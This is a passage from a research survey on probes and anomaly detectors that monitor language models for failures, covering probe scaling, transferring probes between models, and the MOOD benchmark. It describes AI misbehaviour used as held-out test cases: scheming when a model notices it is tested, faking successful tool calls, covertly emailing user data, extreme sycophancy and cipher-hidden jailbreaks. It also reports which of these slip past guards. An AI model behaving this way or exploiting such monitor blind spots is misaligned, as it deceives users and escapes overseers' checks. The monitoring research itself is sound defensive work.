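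There is also some evidence that success depends on the reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* examined wrong answers to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers split the reasoning into steps, restarted the model from many of them, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. In more than half of the failures, the model almost never succeeded even when it started from the question alone, so a probe on the prompt could in principle detect them. In the others, the model had a real chance at the start and lost it at some step, or still had a chance at the end, so such a probe could at best estimate the risk of failure.

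Reading activations later in the reasoning does not automatically solve the problem. The same researchers trained a probe on activations from the whole course of the reasoning, and counted a failure as missed if the probe put the chance of a correct answer at 50 percent or more. In the 8B model, it missed 81 percent of the failures in which one step had ruined an attempt that could have succeeded, and 47 percent of those in which the model still had a chance at the end. Its overall AUROC was 0.81, only slightly better than the 0.77 of a classifier using features of the written reasoning. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, reversed the first probe's ranking by giving the ruined attempts lower scores than the recoverable ones. How a probe is trained therefore affects which failures it misses, and the 81 percent is not a limit set by the activations.

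*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late readings more directly. In Qwen2.5 3B, which is not a reasoning model, a probe scored 0.787 after the first step and 0.800 at the end. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the score rose from 0.686 to 0.852. This is consistent with success being determined later in reasoning models, but the comparison covers only two models.

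The evidence for a change in encoding is the weakest. It rests mainly on the neural-network probe scoring 0.76 at the high setting, where the linear probe scored 0.64. On the school competition problems at that setting, the neural network's rank correlation was only 0.11, against 0.40 for the linear probe. It had only 640 questions to train on there, so it probably memorised them. Linear probes for how hard the problems are for students stayed at 0.83 to 0.84 at all three settings. The activations evidently still represent the question well, but its difficulty for students has become a poorer guide to whether the model will fail.

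To separate these explanations, researchers could sample perhaps a hundred answers to each question at every setting and calculate how well a perfect forecaster would do. A search for better probes would be justified if the current probe fell far below that ceiling, since a probe close to it already extracts nearly all the predictive information in the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues were limited to five answers per question for GPT-OSS-20B, which is too few for this calculation.

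### Beyond 70 billion parameters and into mixtures of experts

The highest published scores for large models need careful interpretation. Yuan and colleagues trained probes on finished reasoning about mathematics problems in six sizes of Qwen2.5. The AUROC was 0.918 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.953 at 3 billion, 0.669 at 7 billion, 0.762 at 14 billion, 0.956 at 32 billion and 0.977 at 72 billion. They attribute the dip to medium-sized models making fewer but less systematic errors.

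A simpler explanation is that the numbers are unreliable. Each comes from cross-validation on the same 100 problems the researchers used to choose the layer. On 200 separate problems, the probe's score for the 1.5B model fell from 0.918 to 0.724, and the researchers report no such test for the three largest models. The 72B model also solved only 33 percent of the problems, against 62 percent for the 7B model. It seems unlikely that the largest model in the family is so much worse at mathematics. If some of its answers were cut off or badly formatted, the probe may have learned to detect that.

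*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports gentler trends for probes that classify correctness. AUROC rises from 0.80 in GPT-2 to 0.84 in GPT-2 Large, and from 0.94 in Qwen2 7B to 0.95 in Qwen2.5 14B. The second pair mixes two generations of Qwen, and a gain of 0.01 is too small to extrapolate from. The best layer also moves, from the last layer in GPT-2 models to between 46 and 75 percent of the way through larger models, so a developer who copied the layer choice from a small GPT-2 would probe the wrong layer.

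Black-box methods also work on larger models. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) estimates uncertainty from the written reasoning alone, by comparing how often a model hedges with how often it checks its work. Its AUROC rose from 0.77 for Qwen3-4B to 0.84 for GPT-OSS-120B. The two models come from different companies, so size may not be the cause. But as long as a large model's written reasoning is this informative, a white-box monitor has to outperform black-box methods to justify requiring access to the model's internals.

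GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks in a layer. Many of the largest models use this design. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say their results may not apply to mixture-of-experts models. In principle, a linear probe works on them without modification, because the subnetworks add their outputs to the same residual stream. GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture of experts, and the 0.78 that Lugoloobi and colleagues measured at its low reasoning setting shows that a linear probe can predict success in at least one such model.

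Predicting results from smaller models is harder for a mixture of experts, because "size" could mean either all the parameters or only those used for each token. The laws that Wu and Wei fitted cover dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. When they left out one model at a time and predicted its probe error, the length of the activation vector worked about as well as the number of parameters across six tasks, and slightly better for detecting false statements. A mixture of experts has only one activation length, so this may be the better measure of size for comparing such models.

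## Whether a probe can be moved from one model to another

Retraining a probe for every new model requires labelled failures, which become scarcer as models improve. It would take less work to translate the weights of a probe that works on a small model for use on a large one. This is the only one of the four kinds of transfer that moves the probe itself.

### Why copying the weights fails

A probe's weights can't be copied to a model whose activations have a different length. Copying also fails between models of equal width, because two models need not store the same information along the same axes. For example, if every activation in a model were rotated by 90 degrees and every layer's weights were adjusted to match, the model would produce the same text, but a probe built for the original would read the wrong direction. Models that start training from different random weights orient their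 activations differently for much the same reason.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and the same activation size (4,096 numbers). The copied probes did no better than chance.

### Translating the weights

The usual remedy is to run both models on the same text, store their activations in pairs, and fit a map from the large model's activations to the small model's:

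h_small ≈ M h_large + c

The matrix M has one row for each number in the small model's activation and one column for each number in the large model's. Least squares finds M and c, often with a penalty that keeps the entries of M small (ridge regression). This step needs no labels. Putting the map into the small probe's formula gives

w·h_small + b ≈ w·(M h_large + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_large + (w·c + b)

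The moved probe therefore has the weights Mᵀw and the constant w·c + b, and it runs on the large model alone.

The probe in the first section's example has w = (1, −2) and b = 0, and it gave the activation (3, 1) a sum of 1 and a score of 0.73. Suppose the fitted map has c = (1, 0) and the rows of M are (0, 2) and (−1, 0), so it swaps the two axes, stretches one and flips the other. If the large model's activation on the same text is (−1, 1), the map gives (2, 1) + (1, 0) = (3, 1), which matches the small model's activation. The moved weights Mᵀw are (2, 2) and the constant is 1, so the sum is −2 + 2 + 1 = 1 and the score is again 0.73. Copying the old weights unchanged would have given a sum of −3 and a score of 0.05.

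The large model might also have a third coordinate, which records whether it recalls a certain fact and varies independently of everything else. This coordinate wouldn't help predict the small model's activations, so least squares would give it a weight of about zero. The moved probe would then have weights (2, 2, 0) and ignore this information, which only the large model has.

Steering vectors need a map in the opposite direction, from the small model to the large one. Several of the experiments below moved steering vectors rather than probes, so they are evidence that the two activation spaces correspond, but they do not test a detector.

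### Evidence from models of one family

Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple trained map. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between the Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, using 180,000 samples of web text. They then trained probes for eight text-classification tasks on the smaller model and moved them to the larger one. On average, the moved probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Probes that read only a few features from a sparse autoencoder also worked on most tasks after being moved, but did poorly on those about code and language until the researchers retrained them.

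For Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues moved sparse autoencoders and steering vectors but no probes. The steering vectors make a model reply in another language, and the results were very uneven. A German vector from the small model made 83 percent of the large model's replies German, compared with 85 percent for a vector computed in the large model. For Greek the figures were 4 and 87 percent. Languages that are common in web text generally moved better. (For French the moved vector won easily, with 69 percent against 9, so a native vector is not always the ceiling.)

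Applying a small model's probe to a large model requires a map from the large model's activations to the small model's, which seems easier to fit than the reverse. When researchers ran the first part of Gemma 2 9B, translated its activations and finished the computation in the 2B model, the loss was 8 percent higher than the 2B model's own. In the other direction, the loss was 39 percent higher than the 9B model's own.

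A map can be fitted with much less data than these were. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used 2,000 unlabelled pairs of activations to move a sentiment probe from Pythia 70M to the 160M and 410M models. The moved probes kept 98.5 and 98.9 percent of the AUROC of probes trained on those models with full labels. But Carmichael found hardly any signal of error in the 410M model after controlling for confidence, and plenty in both smaller models. The sentiment result is therefore little evidence of whether an error probe would still work after the same move.

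Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, hypothesize that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, then for some pair of layers an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) should approximately turn one model's activations into the other's, on every input of the kind they trained on. To test this, they fitted a map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B on ten million tokens and used it to transfer steering vectors. In 13 multiple-choice tests of attitudes and self-description, the effects of the transferred vectors correlated with those of the larger model's own vectors, with average correlations between 0.73 and 0.98. They leave open how large a difference in size the map can bridge, for example whether a model of 100 million parameters could be used to steer one of 70 billion.

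Their explanation of why the map should exist matters more for failure monitors than the correlations do. In their framework, all models trained on similar data share one set of features, and each model stores its own projection of that set. An exact linear map follows if both models activate the same features with the same strength on the same input. This condition is plausible for a feature such as "this text mentions dogs", but it fails for "the answer to this question is known" whenever only one model has learned the answer.

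Moved directions can also be weaker than directions estimated in the target model itself. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used 1,024 harmless inputs to fit a map from an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. The moved direction raised the rate of unsafe tool calls by 3.62 percentage points, compared with 7.38 for a direction estimated in the larger model. With a pair of Qwen models, however, the moved direction had the larger effect.

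### Keeping the probe when a model gets a successor

A probe may not need a map to work on a new model that was trained from the old one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two models derived from each base. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model made by training the base on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The 450 training prompts use the same alarming words in safe and unsafe questions, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person.

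Tsatsos also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated in each successor. In the reasoning models it had rotated by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. On harmful and harmless prompts from another benchmark, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.042.

Such a large rotation does so little damage partly for geometric reasons. If both classes form round Gaussian clouds, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 35 degrees that is 82 percent, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.89. On the reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B, a retrained probe scored 0.930 and the old one scored 0.897. In all four families the old probe kept more of the separation than the cosine predicts, perhaps because some of the rotation was into directions that do not affect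 the probe's output.

This result is useful for monitoring successive versions of a model, but it does not extend to moving a probe from a small model to a large one. A successor starts with its predecessor's weights and so inherits its coordinates. Harmfulness is also a property of the request, so a request labeled harmful remains harmful when the model improves. A probe for wrong answers would be harder to reuse after the same training, because reasoning models solve many problems that their base models fail. Some of the probe's old labels would therefore be wrong even if the directions in activation space had not changed.

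### Measuring distances to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map between activation spaces. They choose a few hundred examples, called anchors, and run every model on them. A new input is then described by the angles between its activation u and the activation v of each anchor:

angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, every model represents an input as 300 angles, whatever the model's width, and rotating all of a model's activations leaves the angles unchanged. In the main version, u and v each combine the activations from all layers into one vector, so there is no need to match layers between models. A probe trained on one model's angles can then take another model's angles as input.

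One of their tasks actually tests failure prediction. The probe reads the first 128 tokens of a model's solution to a competition mathematics problem and predicts whether the final answer will be right. The four models come from different developers and have 4 to 12 billion parameters. A probe moved from one to another had an average AUROC of 0.752, which rose to 0.780 when the researchers picked the source probe that worked best on the other labelled models. An ordinary probe retrained on the monitored model scored 0.779, and a retrained probe that used anchors scored 0.818. With the selected source, the moved probe matched the ordinary retrained one, but an operator who had labels for the monitored model would retrain with anchors and get the higher score.

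The same method failed on GPT-OSS-20B, where the moved probe scored 0.524 and retrained probes scored about 0.785. The model's activations contained a linear signal of correctness, but the rule learned on other models did not detect it. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the model's mixture-of-experts design may be partly responsible, though their comparison cannot separate its effect from that of other differences between the models.

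### Whose failures a moved probe predicts

The main objection to moving an error probe from a small model to a large one is that the two models may fail on different questions. The probe learned from questions the small model got wrong, so even with a perfect map it would predict the small model's failures, and the large model may answer those questions correctly.

Suppose a small model fails 250 of 1,000 questions, a larger one fails 150, and 100 of these failures are shared. The two models both succeed or both fail on 80 percent of the questions. A perfect detector of the small model's failures would catch 67 percent of the larger model's failures and raise false alarms on 18 percent of its correct answers, for an AUROC of 0.745. If the larger model were instead a frontier system that failed only 20 questions, 15 of them shared with the small model, the AUROC would be almost the same, at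 0.755, but 235 of the 250 alarms would be false.

The objection does not apply to properties of the text. Topic, language, sentiment and danger are the same whichever model reads the text, so two capable models can both represent them, and a label collected for one is valid for the other. Most successful moves are of this kind:

| What the probe detects | Moved from and to | AUROC, moved | AUROC, retrained | Same label for both models? |
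|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (Tsatsos) | Qwen2.5 32B to its reasoning successor | 0.942 | 0.958 | Yes |
| Correct option in a multiple-choice question (Bakker and Louizos) | Llama 1B to Llama 70B | 0.948 | 0.960 | Yes |
| Whether a maths solution will be right (Bakker and Louizos) | Among four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters | 0.780 | 0.818 | No |
| Whether a maths solution will be right (Bakker and Louizos) | From those four to GPT-OSS-20B | 0.524 | 0.785 | No |

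The rows also differ in other ways, particularly in how closely the models are related, so the table cannot prove that the kind of label is what matters.

The probe in the second row predicts which option is correct, not whether the model will choose it, so it is not a failure monitor, even though it works across a seventyfold difference in size. When Bakker and Louizos trained and tested it on the 1B model, it scored 0.682 at best, but it scored 0.948 when they moved it to the 70B model. The probe evidently learned a usable rule from the smaller model and applied it to the larger model's greater knowledge. This can happen because the correct option is the same for both models.

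Two other detectors fall between these kinds. *HalluWord* (2026) moves a probe for hallucinated words between vision-language models, which answer questions about images. To fit the map, it replays each response of the new model through the old one and matches words by their position in the text, so the models can have different tokenizers. The probe does detect a failure, but it examines a finished response, and whether a word in that response misdescribes the image does not depend on which model reads it. *SIFT* (2026) looks for written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer, which depends much more on the individual model. Its detector scored 0.78 without a change of model and 0.65 when moved from Llama 3 to Mistral. After training on four models with a term that pulls their features together, it scored 0.71. *SIFT* concludes that the signs of unfaithful reasoning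 are partly specific to each model.

### Shared difficulty as a defence

One reply to the objection is that models tend to fail on the same questions. Ashuach and colleagues compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and about 75 percent of mathematics questions. A detector of shared difficulty would therefore be somewhat useful on all three. Agreement should be lower between a small model and a frontier system, because the frontier system answers many more questions correctly. Difficulty is also only a rough guide to failure, as shown earlier by the weak match between problems that are hard for students and those that are hard for models.

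They then looked only at questions on which two models disagreed. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its success slightly better than another model's did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics, the model's own activations had no advantage. A moved probe should therefore lose less in mathematics than on factual recall. However, all of these probes were trained on labels from the model whose success they predicted, and a moved probe doesn't have those labels.

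A moved probe may still track the large model's uncertainty, because it reads the large model's activations. If both models have a direction for uncertainty, a map fitted on ordinary text may partly align the two directions, since the models are often uncertain in the same places. The moved probe would then score low on a question that is hard only for the small model, because the large model's uncertainty would be low. Least squares does not guarantee this, because it favours whatever best predicts the small model's activations, which may be the difficulty of the text instead.

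Questions that exactly one model gets right can show which of the two happened. On these questions, one model's failure is the other's success, so the moved probe's AUROC for the large model's failures is 1 minus its AUROC for the small model's. An AUROC above 0.5 for the large model means the probe tracks the large model more than the small one, and an AUROC below 0.5 means it is still predicting the small model's failures.

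The same comparison, run on all questions, would help explain the result on GPT-OSS-20B. Shared difficulty alone should have raised the probe's score well above 0.524, unless GPT-OSS-20B's failures are almost unrelated to what is hard for other models. If the moved probe, applied to GPT-OSS-20B's activations, cannot predict the source model's failures on the same problems either, the translation failed. Otherwise, the objection about competence is the better explanation.

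### The comparison that decides

A moved probe is worth using only if it predicts the large model's failures better than any other method that needs equally few resources, and nearly as well as a probe retrained on those failures. All of them should be scored on the same new questions, labelled by whether the large model failed.

The first simple baseline for a transferred probe is a text-only classifier. It should train on the same small-model labels as the original probe, so that the only difference is access to activations. Tsatsos's text-only baseline scored 0.728 on the prompts with matched wording, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes on their base models. On the second benchmark it scored 0.640, and the weakest probe scored only 0.669. Bakker and Louizos do not include a text-only baseline in their main comparison on mathematics, so much of their 0.780 could come from some problems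 being visibly harder than others.

Another alternative to moving a probe is to run the small model on the same prompt and apply its original probe. This gives the small model's exact activations, which the map only estimates. It takes little compute compared with running a frontier system, and doesn't require access to the large model's activations. A moved probe is worth having only if the large model's activations add useful information, as they did when the multiple-choice probe was moved from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one.

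### What labels and maps cost

Mapping uses no labels from the large model, but it does need unlabelled text. The amount varies widely. Bakker and Louizos used 300 anchors, *PRISM* used 1,024 inputs, and Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens. Both models have to process this text, and the large model's activations must be readable, so an outsider without access to them cannot use mapping.

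The work needed to retrain a probe depends mainly on how often the large model fails. To collect 100 failures, an operator has to grade about 250 answers from a model that fails 40 percent of the time, but about 5,000 from one that fails 2 percent of the time. Grading takes almost no effort when a program can check the answer, but a lot when an expert has to read a long report. Moving a probe from another model is most tempting for tasks that need an expert.

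Moving a probe saves less labelling than it seems to, because the operator needs labelled failures from the large model to test it. With 50 failures and many successes, the 95 percent interval around an AUROC of 0.78 is about ±0.08 by the usual approximation, which is too wide to distinguish a moved probe from a retrained one in the mathematics experiment. An operator with enough failures for a convincing test could use some of them to train a new probe.

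Until those labels exist, a moved probe could still monitor a new version of the model during its first weeks. It could then serve as the starting point for retraining. Chen and colleagues did something similar with sparse autoencoders, and starting from a translated version cut the computation needed to train one on the larger model by 30 to 50 percent. Fitting a probe takes so little computation that this saving hardly matters, but a good starting point might reduce the number of labelled failures needed.

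## Whether a monitor recognises failures it was not trained on

Retrained probes and moved probes both depend on labelled failures, and developers cannot label a failure that has not happened yet. To prepare for new failures, they can train a supervised probe on known failures and hope that new ones look similar, or they can use a one-class detector and investigate whatever it flags. The supervised probe may miss a new kind of failure completely, as daviskeene's probe did with shuffled characters. The one-class detector also flags harmless unusual inputs.

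Suppose activations have three coordinates, normal ones scatter around (0, 0, 0) with a variance of 1 along each axis, and the two known kinds of failure lie near (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0). A probe trained on both will have weights roughly proportional to (1, 1, 0). A new failure at (2, 2, 0) gets a weighted sum of 4, higher than the 3 of the known failures, so the probe catches it. A new failure at (0, 0, 3) gets 0, the same as an average normal input. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance would flag this failure, but it would also flag a harmless input at the same point.

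A supervised probe detects known failures much better than a detector fitted only to safe examples. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared the two on six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. A linear probe trained on safe and unsafe examples had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, while the Mahalanobis distance, a one-class method fitted only to safe examples, had 0.76 to 0.91. Sorting the safe examples into clusters and using only a small set of sparse-autoencoder features improved on the plain distance, but the probe still scored higher on every model. They nevertheless argue for one-class detectors, because no labelled set covers the new attacks and categories of harm that keep appearing.

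One-class detectors also seem better at detecting odd form than harmful meaning. The 2026 paper *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* compares a Mahalanobis score computed over all layers with a supervised detector on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The supervised detector's advantage was largest on plainly worded harmful requests and smallest on elaborate role-play templates. That advantage was about a third as large on a larger Qwen2.5 model as on a smaller one.

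### The MOOD benchmark

The most direct test of whether monitors recognise new failures is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark Feng and colleagues published in May 2026. They could not use existing guard models, because developers train these on large safety datasets that may already include the failures meant to be new. Finding failures that are not in those datasets would help only briefly, since developers would train the next generation of models on them.

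This is why the training set of about 85,000 labelled conversations is narrow. The underlying models' pretraining data surely included text about flattery and insecure code, so these failures are absent only from the monitor's safety training. Feng and colleagues argue that a model learns which behaviour counts as bad during safety training.

Four of the seven held-out failures involve unusual prompts. In the jailbreaks, for example, a user hides a dangerous request in a simple cipher. In one set of software-tool conversations, the assistant pretends that a missing function exists or that a failed call succeeded. In another, it secretly makes a call, for example to email the user's data to someone while checking whether 17 is prime. In the last, it answers programming questions with insecure code.

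The other three combine ordinary prompts with unusual responses. The assistant notices that it is being tested and adapts its behaviour to a long-term malicious plan (scheming), lavishly praises a self-confessed murderer (extreme sycophancy), or tries to control what the user does.

A monitor's recall is the share of conversations with a given failure that score above the alarm threshold. The threshold again allows false alarms on 1 percent of familiar, safe conversations. The harmless Swahili conversations are a separate test of false alarms.

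The study tested four ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs. The first takes the highest score from five guard models, on the theory that they will disagree about such inputs. The second fine-tunes a language model on safe conversations and measures its perplexity on new ones. The third, the white-box method, computes the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's activation at the last token. The fourth prompts an instruction-tuned model to state how certain it is that the conversation is acceptable.

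To combine a detector with the guard, they add the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ · unfamiliarity score

They use the largest λ that does not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the held-out failures play no part in the choice.

### What unfamiliarity adds

The results for the guard based on Gemma 2 9B vary enormously between kinds of failure:

| Held-out failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
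|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

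The guard caught 90.8 percent of familiar unsafe conversations. Adding both detectors raised its average on the new failures from 31 to 39 percent, so the best monitor still missed about three in five. It often caught four kinds of new failure but almost never caught the other three. (Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8 percent for the guard alone and 45.7 percent with both detectors, because they include the familiar unsafe conversations.)

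The five-guard ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard, at 29.5 percent, because its members' scores were highly correlated. Adding the instruction-tuned model's uncertainty to the guard gave 34.0 percent.

Perplexity helps detect failures that affect most of a response, such as flattery. But a false report of a successful function call may differ from an honest one by only a few words. If 10 tokens in a 500-token conversation each have a loss of 8 instead of 2, the average loss rises by 0.12, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between conversations.

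Feng and colleagues explain the Mahalanobis results with a plot of activations. Familiar conversations lie mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and the detector brings the largest relative gains for failures far from that line, such as insecure code. But a large relative gain can be tiny in absolute terms if the starting detection rate is near zero. The largest absolute gains were on jailbreaks and scheming, which the guard alone already caught fairly often.

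The source of the activations matters too. Average recall on the new failures was 32.1 percent, barely above the guard alone, when the detector used last-token activations from the pretrained model instead of the fine-tuned guard. This gives reason to doubt that the same detector would work well if fitted to the monitored assistant instead.

The benefit also depends on how many false alarms an operator accepts. Feng and colleagues report this only as averages that include the familiar unsafe conversations. The guard's average detection rate rose from 38.8 to 44.1 percent when the share of familiar safe conversations it could flag rose from 1 to 2 percent, which helped almost as much as adding both detectors. Adding only Mahalanobis distance to the guard raised the average by about 12 points, to 56.3 percent, at the 2 percent limit, but by only about one point at 0.5 percent.

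### Bigger guards and harmless Swahili

In the Qwen2.5 family, recall rose with model size. Averaged over the seven new failures, the guard alone caught 21.5 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, 24.0 percent at 7 billion and 28.5 percent at 32 billion. Adding both detectors raised these averages to 29.9, 31.7 and 37.0 percent. The smallest guard with both detectors therefore caught slightly more than the largest guard alone, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

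That comparison does not hold in the Gemma 2 family. The combination based on the 2-billion-parameter model caught 27.4 percent, while the 27-billion-parameter guard alone caught 32.9 percent. The combination's recall also fell from 39.2 percent at 9 billion parameters to 33.3 percent at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. They expect recall to keep rising in larger models, but until someone tests their explanation for the Gemma drop, the support for that expectation comes mostly from three sizes of Qwen.

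The drawback of the Mahalanobis distance is that it raised many false alarms on Swahili, as described earlier, although 20 harmless Swahili examples largely stopped them. Perplexity was much less sensitive, flagging 10.9 percent of the Swahili conversations when combined with the guard. The guard alone flagged none. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so whether the guard would detect harm in Swahili is unknown.

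Adding examples works well as a repair once somebody has noticed the new language and checked that the conversations are harmless. A deployed system will receive many other kinds of unfamiliar but harmless input, such as new file formats, professions and slang, and each may need the same repair. Worryingly, the Mahalanobis combination flagged nearly all the harmless translations but only 1.8 percent of the insecure code, so the detector's measure of how unusual an input is provides a poor guide to how harmful it is.

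### From misconduct to error

MOOD measures misaligned behaviour, so its recall figures are not estimates of recall on competence failures. A guard can learn to recognise flattery or threats from the text of a conversation. But a wrong date in an otherwise ordinary answer looks just like a right one, so there is nothing unusual for a one-class detector to flag.

The closest equivalent for errors is ProbeDrift, an evaluation framework. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes for it (*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, 2026). They kept the amount of training data constant but made the data progressively less similar to the test data. Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, shows how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least certain ones are removed. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.

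These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Probe's training data | Hidden-state probe, short answers | Mahalanobis-based probe, short answers | Hidden-state probe, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training examples | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.15 | 0.07 |
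| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

On short answers, the probability the model assigned to its whole answer scored 0.57 without any training, and the hidden-state probe beat it only on data similar to its training data. On long answers, output confidence was useless (−0.01), but the probe also lost most of its predictive power when the dataset changed. Some of that loss comes from the automatic measure of correctness. When a language model graded the long answers instead, the probe still scored 0.08 to 0.14 on new datasets.

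Probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still worked, so the activations did contain information about errors. But the relationship between the activations and correctness changed between datasets, which agrees with the finding in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) that truthfulness probes generally fail on new tasks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that every detector it tested did no better than chance on unfamiliar data.

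Supervised error probes are thus weak on new tasks, but the Mahalanobis-based probes in ProbeDrift did not solve this problem. For competence failures, MOOD is useful for its method of withholding whole kinds of failure from training and keeping the false-alarm rate constant, rather than for its choice of detector.

### Quirky models

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a model's internal features to detect when it is producing answers in an abnormal way, without assuming what triggers the change. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, tested the idea on "quirky" models, which it fine-tuned to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained "Alice" and to use a fallible rule of thumb when it contained "Bob". This test is closer to competence failure than MOOD is, because the faulty rule simply produces mistakes.

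In the original version, a detector could take a shortcut by recognising the name. EleutherAI replaced Alice and Bob with groups of similar names, and used different names in the detector's normal examples than in the test. It also drew the normal examples from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test examples from the hardest quarter. A detector therefore had to recognise the faulty rule without flagging examples just because they had new names or harder questions.

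Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran this test on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their detectors used residual-stream activations, sparse-autoencoder features, or estimates of how much each attention head affected the choice between "Yes" and "No". The detector that scored activations by Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama.

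On the five arithmetic datasets, the best detector for each scored between 0.976 and 1.000 on both models. These figures somewhat overstate performance because each is the best result from many combinations of detector and layer. On questions about city populations, the average score across detectors was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, although both models had learned to answer differently for Bob. Sentiment questions were hard to separate on both models.

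The shift between easy and hard questions caused part of the problem. On the population questions, the answer was "true" for every normal example in the easy set and "false" for every normal example in the test. A detector that treats a change of answer as an anomaly will therefore flag normal behaviour.

Changing the one-class score helped little. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs correlated at 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour detector and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counts newly active sparse-autoencoder features. Giving the detector unlabelled test examples raised the average AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but an operator cannot do this before the first failure occurs.

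The Mahalanobis distance succeeded here by detecting an unusual way of answering, whether or not the answer was wrong. It separated Alice's contexts from Bob's slightly better on questions where the two would give the same answer (0.828 on Mistral) than on questions where they would disagree (0.790).

Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful in low-stakes settings, but need considerable improvement before anyone relies on them in higher-stakes ones. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

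### Normal transitions between layers

A one-class detector can also learn how activity normally changes from layer to layer. Shaheen and Mendelson built one for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using only normal text. At each layer they averaged the sparse-autoencoder features over all tokens, discarded features that are active in most text, and kept the ten strongest. They then counted how often feature i at one layer accompanied feature j at the next:

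p(j given i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

C(i, j) is the number of normal texts with that pair, N(i) is the total for all pairs starting at i, and D is the number of available features. The constant α gives unseen pairs a nonzero probability. The anomaly score is the average of −log p over all pairs and layers, so a pair with a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.3 and one with 0.00001 contributes 11.5.

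Transitions seem to add information. A simpler version that only checked whether features had occurred in normal text had an average AUROC of 0.84 for single features and 0.92 for pairs in neighbouring layers.

With newsgroup posts as normal text, the full detector scored 0.917 on film reviews in the smaller model and 0.954 in the larger one. A rival method, which compares the text's probability under the original model and under a copy fine-tuned on normal text, scored above 0.99. On a subtler task, in which one news topic was normal and the others were not, the transition detector's AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.98 for the 2-billion-parameter model, against 0.73 to 0.82 for the rival. With the larger Gemma, its AUROCs were only 0.81 to 0.90, so the gain from size on film reviews did not extend to news topics.

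The monitor performed worst on CLINC150, a collection of short requests covering 150 normal purposes. On the smaller model its AUROC was 0.739, and catching 95 percent of the out-of-scope requests meant flagging 83 percent of the normal ones. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the features, which they say are too coarse to distinguish so many narrow purposes.

The detector's misses show that it learned to recognise topic. When business news was the normal class, the technology articles it failed to flag were mostly about earnings and takeovers. This behaviour suits a company that wants its assistant to stay on topic, but it would not help detect competence failures, because a wrong answer about earnings follows the same transitions as a right one.

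### Supervised probes trained on varied data

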